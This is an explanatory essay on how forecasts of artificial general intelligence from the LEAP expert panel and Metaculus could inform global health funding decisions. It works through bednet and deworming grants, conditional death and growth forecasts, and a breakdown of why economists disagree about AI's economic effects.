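# Can forecasts of artificial general intelligence be turned into usable predictions for global health and other causes?

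## What would make a prediction about AGI actionable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and partly about what would count as AGI. For a long time these questions mattered mainly to people who work on AI, but they now also matter to people who fund or run work on malaria, extreme poverty, farm animals and other problems that philanthropists call causes. AGI could change these problems, for instance by speeding up the search for vaccines or by removing jobs that poor countries were counting on. To act on that possibility, a donor needs to know how large the change would be, where it would happen and by when.

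A funder is choosing among three proposals. The first would provide insecticide-treated bednets, which protect children from malaria for two or three years. The second would give children cheap pills that clear parasitic worms, largely to raise their earnings as adults. The third would build the capacity to run clinical trials in Africa, which is worth more the more new treatments there are to test. If someone tells the funder that AGI may arrive within a few years, what should the funder change?

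The arrival date alone does not settle the question, because the three proposals produce their benefits at such different times. The bednet proposal resembles a grant that GiveWell, an American nonprofit that ranks giving opportunities by the good they do per dollar, made in 2026. The grant, GiveWell's largest ever, provides $276 million for about 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the nets will be distributed from 2027 through 2029 and avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly one for every $4,100 of the grant. The nets wear out fast, and the share of children under one who sleep under a net falls from more than 80 percent just after a campaign to about 50 percent after two years and about 20 percent after three. Most of the protection will be over by about 2032.

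Deworming's benefits arrive on a different timescale. GiveWell relies mainly on a randomised trial in Kenya that measured income about 10, 15 and 20 years after children took the pills. According to *Deworming and decay*, a critique by the Happier Lives Institute, GiveWell's model counts gains over 40 years. The critique argues that the gains shrink by about 12 percent a year, in which case more of the value comes early. On either view, a child who takes the pills in 2027 will earn most of the extra income in a world that AGI may have changed.

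### The terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) compared the definitions then in use. Wikipedia defined AGI as AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Surveys of AI researchers used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. AI could plausibly carry out most professions years before it could do every task, so two forecasters who expect the same progress can give different dates for "AGI".

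Karnofsky preferred a term of his own, transformative AI, which he defined by its effect: AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, under which any of the following would qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
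- AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

He conceded that even this was far from precise. But it does capture something a health funder cares about. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could count as transformative even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities, and it might matter more for malaria than a system that could do every office job.

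A forecast of AGI gives a date for when AI will have a certain ability, and all the effects of that ability still have to be worked out. Transformative AI has an enormous effect by definition, but that effect could be on American wages, with no change in child deaths in the DRC.

Funders compare grants using cost-effectiveness analyses, which estimate the good done per dollar. GiveWell (2026) defines one unit of value as doubling the consumption of a person living on $2.15 a day. Its benchmark programme produces about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for about $330. As of May 2026, GiveWell funds programmes it estimates to be at least six times as cost-effective as the benchmark, which means about $55 or less per unit. It warns against taking these estimates literally. Their main use is to separate grants that meet the funding bar from those that don't.

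The analysis needs a discount rate for later benefits, which is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. GiveWell (2020) chose 4 percent. Of this, 1.7 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future, so extra income will help them less. Another 0.9 points reflect benefits of having money early that compound over time, such as better nutrition. The remaining 1.4 points cover the chance that something unforeseen, such as a major change in economic structure, stops the benefit from arriving. The researcher who gave an independent view would have chosen 6 percent. At 4 percent, a gain 20 years away counts for about 46 percent of the same gain today. If a programme raised income equally in each of the next 40 years, about 59 percent of its discounted value would come after year ten.

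GiveWell applies this rate to income and does not discount deaths averted. A forecast of AGI therefore has an obvious place in the deworming calculation, through the expected growth of incomes and the chance of upheaval. It can affect the calculation for nets only by changing the estimate of how many children would die without them.

### From capability to the value of a grant

Several steps separate the claim that AI can do something from the conclusion that a grant is worth less than we thought, and each step requires a different kind of number. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical malaria vaccine that would compete with bed nets.

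| Link | Number it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | A probability for each date, for a stated level of ability | The chance that by 2030 AI can do all the work of a vaccine researcher |
| Research output | A rate, compared with today's | Vaccine candidates ready for human trials each year |
| Approved product | A chance of success and a duration | The share of candidates that pass trials, and the years from first trial to approval |
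| Delivery | A share of people reached, by year | The share of children under five in the DRC vaccinated by 2035 |
| Health or income outcome | A change from what would have happened anyway | Malaria deaths per 1,000 children |
| Value of a grant | Good done per dollar | Deaths averted per $1 million spent on nets in 2035 |

The uncertainty grows with each link. If a forecaster is 80 percent sure of each of the first five links, given that the previous ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only about 33 percent. The time each link takes also adds up, so a research breakthrough in 2030 is little help in predicting 2032 unless trials, approval and manufacture are all very quick.

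Most public discussion concerns the top of the table, but the nets show how much can go wrong lower down. Bednets already exist, yet earlier campaigns in the DRC ran late because the government did not have the money to plan a full cycle in advance, and the Global Fund, the largest malaria funder, allows no single country more than 10 percent of its malaria money. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025), an essay from the research group Rethink Priorities, gives HIV as a harsher example. HIV drugs are extraordinarily good, but political changes in the United States took away much of the money and staff that delivered them. The essay argues that AI is likely to help most with invention and is much less certain to help with politics or culture.

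For deworming, AI would matter through its effect on wages, prices and jobs in the places where the treated children grow up, and no new product would be needed. The middle rows of the table would then hold forecasts about a country's economy instead of a vaccine's trials.

### A test

A funder can use a prediction if it specifies a measurable quantity, a place, a date, a condition, a range of uncertainty, and a decision that would change if the predicted number changed.

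The place a forecast covers matters, because a forecast for "Africa" would hide differences in how many deaths a bed net averts. GiveWell estimates that without nets, malaria would kill 0.88 percent of young children in the areas of the DRC that its grant covers, compared with 0.47 percent in Côte d'Ivoire. A net that cut the risk by the same fraction in both would avert nearly twice as many deaths in the DRC.

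A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens, such as malaria deaths in 2035 if AI progress is rapid. The condition allows people who disagree about AI timelines to use the same forecast, because each can supply their own probability that progress will be rapid.

Funders need the range written down so they can check whether their decision would be the same at both ends, but it does not have to be narrow. GiveWell calls the data on malaria deaths in the DRC imprecise. It estimated malaria's share of deaths there at 56 percent, found a study in Sierra Leone that had used tissue sampling to reach a figure of about 43 percent, judged the two broadly similar and went ahead.

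In the prediction "AI will cure most diseases", "most" could mean most of the diseases in a medical textbook, many of them very rare, or the few that cause most deaths. "Cure" could mean that a treatment exists or that patients get it. The sentence gives no place, date or range, and sets no condition on the kind of AI. Its worst defect is that two funders could both believe it and do opposite things. One might stop paying for bed nets because a cure is coming, while the other pays for more nets to keep children alive until it arrives.

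A published forecast does much better. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The three diseases killed about 2.5 million in 2023. The forecast includes a quantity, a date and a condition, with each level of AI progress described in writing for the forecasters. However, it covers only the world as a whole, and its headline figures are medians with no range. It also has no bearing on nets for 2027, which will have worn out two decades before 2050. It is more relevant to the clinical-trial proposal, because the products that would save an extra 1.15 million lives in 2050 under rapid progress will have to be tested first.

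A prediction that passes the whole test might read: "If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, malaria will kill between 15,000 and 50,000 people in the DRC in 2035. If progress is slow, it will kill between 45,000 and 75,000. Each range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true number." These forecasts are invented, but the current death toll they start from is real. The DRC has around 11 percent of the world's roughly 600,000 yearly malaria deaths, or about 66,000.

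A funder could use this prediction to decide whether to commit money now to a bed net campaign in 2035. Suppose the campaign would be worth 12 times GiveWell's benchmark at today's death toll, its value falls in proportion to malaria deaths, and the funding bar is still six times the benchmark. The campaign would drop below the bar once deaths fell under about 33,000. If AI progress is slow, the whole predicted range of deaths lies above that point, and the funder can commit the money now. If progress is rapid, the range straddles that point, and the funder has a reason to sign a shorter contract or wait. A real analysis would be messier, but a funder can use a prediction in this form.

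### Should timelines change anything yet?

In August 2022, freedomandutility (2022) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, whether anyone was making such adjustments. The post, *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, mentioned choices such as whether to donate now or later and whether to prefer quick, risky approaches to slow reform. Most of those who answered thought that people in other causes did largely ignore AGI, but they disagreed about whether this was a mistake.

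Tristan Cook argued in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022) that timelines should already affect grants. He proposed that funders separate "fast" interventions, such as pain relief, which help at once, from "slow" ones, such as education, which help over many years. If AGI were certain to arrive in a year, and slow interventions did nothing after that, all the money should go to fast ones. If the chance of AGI arriving by then were 50 percent, fast interventions should get somewhat more than if it were 10 percent. Conrad (2026) makes the general case from within animal-welfare funding in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*.

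Much depends on Cook's assumption that slow benefits stop when AGI arrives. Extra income from deworming might become nearly worthless if AGI made everyone in Kenya rich, but it might matter as much as ever if the gains didn't reach them. Saving lives could instead become more valuable, as one commenter pointed out, because people kept alive until a powerful and benevolent AI appears would benefit from it. Another commenter found the whole idea close to parody, because a funder who really believed AGI was near would surely try to influence how it went rather than rush to buy short-lived improvements in welfare. Cook replied that these causes are worth supporting in their own right. That seems fair, since plenty of donors have reasons to stay with global health whatever they believe about AI.

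A staff member of the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that buys the nets for GiveWell's grant, took the opposite view from Cook. Posting as Sjlver and speaking only personally, the staff member wrote that "AGI timelines don't matter" in day-to-day work. The job was to make net distributions more efficient and transparent, and AGI did not yet help with that. This is a strong position for nets, because they wear out so soon. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay made the same point in 2025: AGI should change a donor's willingness to fund nets only if its effects will arrive within about four years. The argument does not apply to deworming or anything else whose benefits arrive over decades. Sjlver added that the foundation does closely follow vaccines, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a mosquito population) and new insecticides. If AI makes any of these arrive sooner,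 AGI timelines will matter to the foundation after all.

Another participant, Sharmake, gave a different defence of ignoring AGI, arguing that organisations that plan for an ordinary future are a hedge in case AGI does not come. This argument works for a donor community as a whole, as long as someone else plans for AGI. It is less help to a single funder deciding how much of its budget to use as a hedge.

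Some take a middle position, that AGI's effects are too uncertain to quantify but not too uncertain to prepare for. Minh Nguyen wrote in the same exchange that an "actionable, quantitative prediction" of AGI's effect on other causes was "quite far off", and that producing one would take large teams of economists, doctors and policy analysts. Nguyen still saw some value in working through scenarios across causes. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, takes a similar position. It does not expect to resolve the uncertainty, but its call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), offers money for preparation.

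Nguyen's "quite far off" is now only partly true. Quantitative predictions exist, such as the forecasts of deaths in 2050. But those forecasts go from AI progress, in the first row of the table, almost directly to a death toll, near the last row. Each expert has to use judgement to fill in the research, approvals and deliveries in between.

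## What do forecasters expect for health and income?

The forecast of deaths in 2050 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025. In the tenth survey, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, the institute asked how AI might improve health, income and happiness. The other main source is Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and see what the crowd expects. It has a set of questions about the world five years after AGI.

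### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts from four equally weighted groups: computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, and people who work on AI policy. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. Members of the American public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

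The institute did not recruit any of these people for their knowledge of malaria or of health systems in poor countries. It also adjusts the results to match the mix of experts it set out to reach. Of those experts, 60 percent live in North America, 23 percent in Europe, 14 percent in Asia and 3 percent everywhere else, including Africa. It is sensible to ask this panel how fast AI will improve, but most of its members are probably educated outsiders on questions such as how many Congolese children will get a new vaccine.

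Most of the forecasts in the tenth wave depend on whether AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the previous wave, describes a slow scenario in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute's summary of a separate survey that included economists, describes a moderate scenario in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories.

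Only the condition concerns 2030. The main outcomes are life satisfaction in 2040, disease deaths and economic growth in 2050, and life expectancy in 2100.

### Deaths, growth and life satisfaction

The median expert forecasts that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. These tolls are about 34 and 80 percent below the 2023 level, which means a decline of about 1.5 percent a year in the slow scenario and nearly 6 percent in the rapid one. Superforecasters and the public gave forecasts with the same pattern, though with smaller gaps between the scenarios.

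The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many forecasters doubted treatments discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems. Several thought AI could save lives by making poor countries richer. If that is the main way AI saves lives, the forecast for deaths depends on the forecast for growth, and the panel does not expect much extra growth in poor countries.

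Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow by 5 percent in 2050. Emerging and developing economies grew by nearly 6 percent a year in the 2000s and by 4.4 percent in 2025. The median expert expects them to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. Poorer countries would therefore grow faster than they do now but catch up with rich countries more slowly. At growth rates of 4.4 and 2 percent, the ratio of rich countries' total output to poorer countries' output halves in about 30 years. At 6 and 5 percent, halving takes more than 70 years.

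Some respondents argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and leave workers elsewhere stuck in low-productivity jobs. But the forecasts also have a long upper tail that the medians don't show. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that emerging and developing economies would grow by at least 11 percent in 2050, a rate at which an economy doubles in under seven years.

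The life-expectancy forecasts cover only the United States, so a global health funder can use them mainly as a sign of how much better the panel expects medicine to get. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79. By 2100, after another 77 years, the median expert expects it to be 85 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The rapid scenario, in which AI outdoes the best human researchers from 2030, therefore implies a gain of 16 years, only three more than in the previous 77 years. Once most people reach old age, each extra year of life expectancy requires a larger cut in death rates, which helps explain why the forecast gain isn't larger. Many forecasters also expected the gains to be uneven across income groups.

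For life satisfaction, the institute used a Gallup survey in which people rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are no higher than 5.5 or 5.6, whichever scenario they assume, and none exceeds 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much. The scenarios would therefore look similar to a donor who measures success by life satisfaction, even though forecast deaths differ threefold between them.

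In the previous wave, the same panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 5 percent if progress is rapid and 1 percent if it is slow. A 5 percent risk barely changes a median forecast of disease deaths, so the figure of 500,000 is best read as a forecast for a world with rapid progress and no such catastrophe.

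### An expected number of deaths

A funder who does not know which scenario will come about can weight each death forecast by the probability of its scenario. The average expert in Murphy and colleagues gave 28 percent to slow progress and 23 percent to rapid progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. If M stands for deaths in 2050 under moderate progress, in millions, then:

Expected deaths = (0.28 × 1.65) + (0.49 × M) + (0.23 × 0.5) = 0.577 + 0.49M

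The institute's summary of the tenth wave gives no value for M. M presumably lies between the other two forecasts, so the expected number of deaths lies between 0.82 million and 1.39 million. If M is halfway between those forecasts, the expected number is about 1.1 million, 56 percent fewer than in 2023.

Other people weight the scenarios differently, which changes the result. The economists in the separate survey gave 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid, which leaves 39 percent for slow. The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave 3 percent to slow progress, 48 percent to moderate and 49 percent to rapid, the highest figure for rapid progress from any superforecaster in that survey.

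| Source of the weights | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected deaths in 2050 | With M halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 28% | 49% | 23% | 0.82 to 1.39 million | 1.10 million |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 0.95 to 1.49 million | 1.22 million |
| Bayesian Investor | 3% | 48% | 49% | 0.53 to 1.09 million | 0.81 million |

People who disagree sharply about the chances of slow and rapid progress all give the moderate scenario about half the weight. As a result, uncertainty about M, the figure for that scenario, affects the expected toll more than replacing the economists' weights with those of an extreme superforecaster. M is the most useful missing number for this calculation, though public argument about AI tends to concentrate on the slow and rapid scenarios.

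The weights need careful interpretation. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality, not how probable each scenario was. A forecaster who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everybody will.

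A scenario can also be the "best match" without fully coming true. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25 percent chance that this happens by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Yet the panel had given 23 percent to the rapid scenario by 2030, and AI in that scenario can also do physical work. Much of the 23 percent probably belongs to worlds that fall short of the rapid scenario but are closer to it than to the moderate one. Deaths in those worlds would probably be above 500,000, which would make the sum too low.

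There is also a reason to move the weights the other way and give less weight to the slow scenario, in which AI stays close to its 2025 level. The experts gave their weights in 2025, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and, to a lesser extent, AI experts underestimated AI progress over the following 18 months.

Finally, an expected value should average the mean forecast in each scenario, but LEAP's figures are medians. If there is a small chance of, say, a collapse in HIV funding or widespread drug-resistant tuberculosis, the mean will be higher than the median. The figure of 1.1 million roughly indicates what the panel's views imply, but it is too rough for a funder to rely on its second digit.

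### Five years after AGI

Metaculus ties its forecasts to the arrival of AGI itself. By late October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system. The median was November 8, 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Part of the gap of nearly 20 years between Metaculus and LEAP comes from their different definitions of AGI. The Metaculus question is about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a general system. LEAP's definition requires a system that is already on sale and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. "Five years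 after AGI" therefore means about 2035 to the Metaculus crowd and about 2055 to the LEAP experts.

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) contains 33 questions, most of which assume that AGI does not cause human extinction. Three of them bear directly on global health and poverty:

| Five years after AGI | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 | 40.9 to 103 | 14 |
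| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.47% | 3.19% to 8.26% | 35 |
| Yearly growth of the world economy | 7.41% | 3.38% to 11.6% | 35 |

The median forecast for the world's population at that point, from another question in the series, is 8.79 billion. Combining the medians gives about 6.2 million deaths a year from infectious disease and about 570 million people in extreme poverty, in a world economy growing by more than 7 percent. The few people who answered evidently do not expect AGI to eliminate these problems within five years. They are also not all sure of a boom, since the lower end of the growth range is not far above the recent world rate of about 3 percent.

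About 1,900 people have forecast the date of AGI, but only 14 have forecast its effect on infectious disease. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the global annual death rate* (2024) has no comments, so readers can't see the reasoning behind the estimate. The median was 69 in October 2025, with 15 forecasters, and had barely moved a year later. The forecasters may have reconsidered and kept their estimates, or they may not have returned to the question. On Metaculus' question about extreme poverty, the median rose from 5 percent in March 2025 to 6.47 percent, while the number of forecasters rose from 27 to 35. With so few forecasters, the newcomers alone could account for the rise.

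The difference between the death rate of 70.7 forecast for five years after AGI and a forecast that doesn't assume AGI is not the number of deaths that AGI would prevent. Metaculus' *What will be the global annual death rate (per 100,000 people)* provides forecasts that don't assume AGI, for infectious disease in four calendar years. The medians are 102, 87.3, 61 and 11.4, so 70.7 falls between the second and third. The ranges around the lower medians are very wide, and the middle half for the lowest runs from 1.4 to 70.1.

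One problem is that the date of the conditional forecast depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2028, the forecast is for 2033, and if it arrives in 2036, for 2041. Death rates would probably fall over those eight years anyway, so part of any difference between the answers to the two questions is due to the passage of time.

A less obvious problem is that a forecast without a condition already includes the chance of AGI. Let p be the probability that AGI has arrived, A the death rate if it has, and N the death rate if it has not. The unconditional forecast U is then:

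U = pA + (1 − p)N, and therefore U − A = (1 − p)(N − A)

A funder wants to know N − A, but the comparison gives only a fraction of it. If we treat 87.3 and 70.7 as if they were forecasts for the same year, the gap is 16.6 deaths per 100,000. If forecasters thought there was a 25 percent chance that AGI would have arrived by then, that gap would imply that death rates are 22 per 100,000 lower with AGI than without it. A 75 percent chance would imply a difference of 66. For any given effect, the gap shrinks as forecasters consider AGI more likely. The equation holds exactly for means and only roughly for medians.

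Even N − A would not be purely the effect of AGI. A world that gets AGI early may also have avoided a major war or spent more on science, both of which also affect disease. Different groups of people also answered the two questions. LEAP's comparison is cleaner because the same people forecast the same year in both scenarios, but slow and rapid worlds could still differ in ways that AI did not cause.

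### Could a funder use these numbers?

The main weakness of LEAP's death forecast is that it combines deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV worldwide into one total. Malaria accounts for roughly 600,000 of the 2.5 million deaths in 2023. If the combined toll is 500,000 in 2050, malaria could have disappeared, or it could still kill almost 500,000 people, a sixth fewer than now, while tuberculosis and HIV have almost gone. The case for bed nets would end in the first scenario but remain largely intact in the second. The world total could also fall a long way while deaths in the DRC hardly changed.

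A forecast for 2050 also leaves open how many people will die in earlier years, such as 2035, the year of the hypothetical bed net campaign. Suppose deaths from the three diseases follow the slow path until 2030 and then fall at a steady rate to 500,000 in 2050. There would be about 1.5 million deaths in 2035, compared with 2.1 million on the slow path. But if AI has no effect on deaths until 2040, because trials, factories and clinics take that long, there would be 2.1 million deaths in 2035 in both scenarios, and rapid progress would give the funder no reason to shrink the campaign.

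A funder would also want the range of forecasts, which appears to be wide. On the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For one of those questions, experts estimated what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with recent AI methods. The highest quarter of estimates were above 50 percent, and the lowest quarter were below 10 percent.

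The growth forecasts are closer to what a funder of deworming could use, because the value of extra income depends on how rich people would have been anyway. But "emerging and developing economies" includes China and India as well as Kenya, so growth in that group could reach 6 percent without Kenya growing any faster. Metaculus asks about extreme poverty directly, and its range is public, but its forecast covers the whole world, has no fixed date and comes from 35 people.

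Health planners are used to forecasts that depend on how much governments and donors spend. For example, *The case for optimal investment in combating HIV, tuberculosis, and malaria*, a modelling study of 2027 to 2029, estimates that each dollar could create up to $19 in health value. The Global Fund, which has an obvious interest in a high figure, paid for the study. Funders can influence spending, but a malaria donor can't control the speed of AI progress, on which LEAP's forecasts depend. For the 2035 campaign, the donor would need a forecast of malaria deaths in the DRC at a stated level of spending, under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

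## Why do experts disagree about the effects of the same AI?

Even forecasters who assume the same AI progress can disagree about its effects. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the wide spread of job forecasts to uncertainty about how fast AI improves, how fast businesses adopt it, how well it can replace human workers, and how well firms and workers adapt. A scenario specifies only how fast AI improves, so each forecaster has to make their own assumptions about the rest.

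For a funder, it matters whether experts disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do. In the first case, the funder can adjust its plans as new systems are released and the answer becomes clear. In the second, experts would still disagree about the value of a bed net campaign in 2035 even if they were certain about AI progress.

### Two explanations

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth. Two estimates from 2023 were 1.5 percentage points (Goldman Sachs) and 2.8 points (the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek), and some people in the AI industry expect far more. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over its current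 impact, how quickly people will adopt it, or how readily AI-made services can replace human ones.

In March 2026, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues published the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economic effects of AI. They reached the opposite conclusion, that economists disagree mainly about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy.

### What the survey asked

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 121 of those who finished met the criteria: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours on average. Only two of the economists were among the Nobel laureates and other famous names the researchers had tried to recruit. The economists who took part were also younger and more often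 European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. If progress is slow, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. If it is moderate, AI can handle nearly all such jobs that take five days. If it is rapid, AI surpasses every freelance programmer, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told participants that regulation or practical difficulties could delay the use of these abilities.

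Economists disagreed widely about which scenario was likely. The middle half of their probability estimates ran from 17 to 60 percent for slow progress, 32 to 65 percent for moderate and 7 to 20 percent for rapid. The table shows each group's median probability of rapid progress and its median forecasts for yearly US economic growth.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress (middle half) | Growth 2025–29, all things considered | Growth 2025–29 if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–49, all things considered | Growth 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
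|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (7–20%) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% (5–20%) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% (5–15%) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 19% (5–25%) | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The US economy grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025. The median economist's forecast under rapid progress is only about one point higher, even though AI and robots in that scenario outperform people at most work. The most common explanation economists gave was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

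The median forecasts have wide uncertainty ranges. For 2045–49, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the rapid scenario would be 1 percent or lower, and a 10 percent chance that it would be 7 percent or higher. The corresponding figures for AI experts were 2.3 and 9.3 percent.

### Splitting up the disagreement

The researchers divided the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into four parts to find out why the forecasts differed. A small invented example about malaria deaths in the DRC in 2035 shows how the method works.

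Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 30 percent chance. A expects 20,000 deaths if progress is rapid, because new vaccines would arrive in time, and 60,000 otherwise. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and expects 60,000 deaths either way, because B thinks no new vaccine could reach Congolese children by 2035. Within each scenario, both forecasters' estimates have a standard deviation of 10,000 deaths. The calculation below counts deaths in thousands.

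1. **Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario.** The standard deviation is 10, so the variance is 10² = 100.
2. **Disagreement about effects.** If progress is rapid, A expects 20 and B expects 60. A considers this scenario three times as likely as B does, so the method gives A three times the weight, and the average is 30. The variance around that average is (0.75 × 10²) + (0.25 × 30²) = 300. The average probability of rapid progress is 20 percent, so this contributes 0.2 × 300 = 60. If progress isn't rapid, A and B agree, which contributes nothing.
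3. **Disagreement about AI progress.** Now suppose both forecasters accepted the pooled averages of 30 deaths with rapid progress and 60 without it, and kept their own probabilities. A would expect 51 and B would expect 57. Each is 3 away from the midpoint, so the variance is 3² = 9.
4. **Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.** The scenarios are 30 apart. For A this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 30² = 189, and for B it gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 30² = 81. The average is 135.

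Disagreement about effects accounts for 60 of the total of 304, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for 9. A simpler check also suggests that disagreement about effects matters more. B would still expect 60,000 deaths after adopting A's probability of rapid progress, but would expect 56,000 after adopting A's view of what rapid progress would do.

The next table compares the example with the Forecasting Research Institute's results for economists.

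| Source of variance | Malaria example | US growth, 2025–29 | US growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 32.9% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 19.7% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 44.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from forecasters' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Nearly all of the variance that comes from disagreement is due to disagreement about AI's effects. Such disagreement accounts for a larger share, 62 percent, of the variance in AI experts' forecasts of how many American adults, as a percentage, will be working or looking for work in 2050. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for less than 1 percent.

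The contrast between 16.1 and 0.3 percent exaggerates the gap between the two sources of disagreement, because variance squares every difference. The published figures imply that economists' probabilities of rapid progress typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and that rapid progress adds about one percentage point to expected growth. Disagreement about progress therefore typically moves an economist's growth forecast by about 0.08 percentage points, while disagreement about effects moves it by about 0.6, roughly seven times as much.

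### Does the finding hold up?

The 2025–29 result is a weak test of Cunningham's view. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, after the growth in question has happened, so beliefs about AI progress had little chance to matter. The result for 2045–49 is better evidence, and it shows the same pattern.

The method also combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because the researchers asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. As a result, when economists disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate, the method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects rather than about AI itself. The error is probably small. The median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are close, at 2.0 and 2.6 percent, so differences in the probabilities economists assign to them could account for only one or two percent of the total variance.

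A bigger concern is that "effects within a scenario" includes disagreements that have nothing to do with AI, such as how much immigration America will have. Of the 16.1 percent, 10.5 points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. The 5.6 is the fairer measure of disagreement about what very capable AI would do, and it is still far above 0.3.

Participants may also have read the same scenario differently. Each scenario covers research, programming, creative work and robotics, and one economist might picture highly capable software with limited robots while another pictures both as highly capable. The institute accepts that this would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. It thinks the effect was limited, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, with faster progress in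 thinking and slower progress in robotics.

Several other features of the survey could have made rapid progress look less important than participants believed:

- The survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question, which may have pulled forecasts toward past growth rates.
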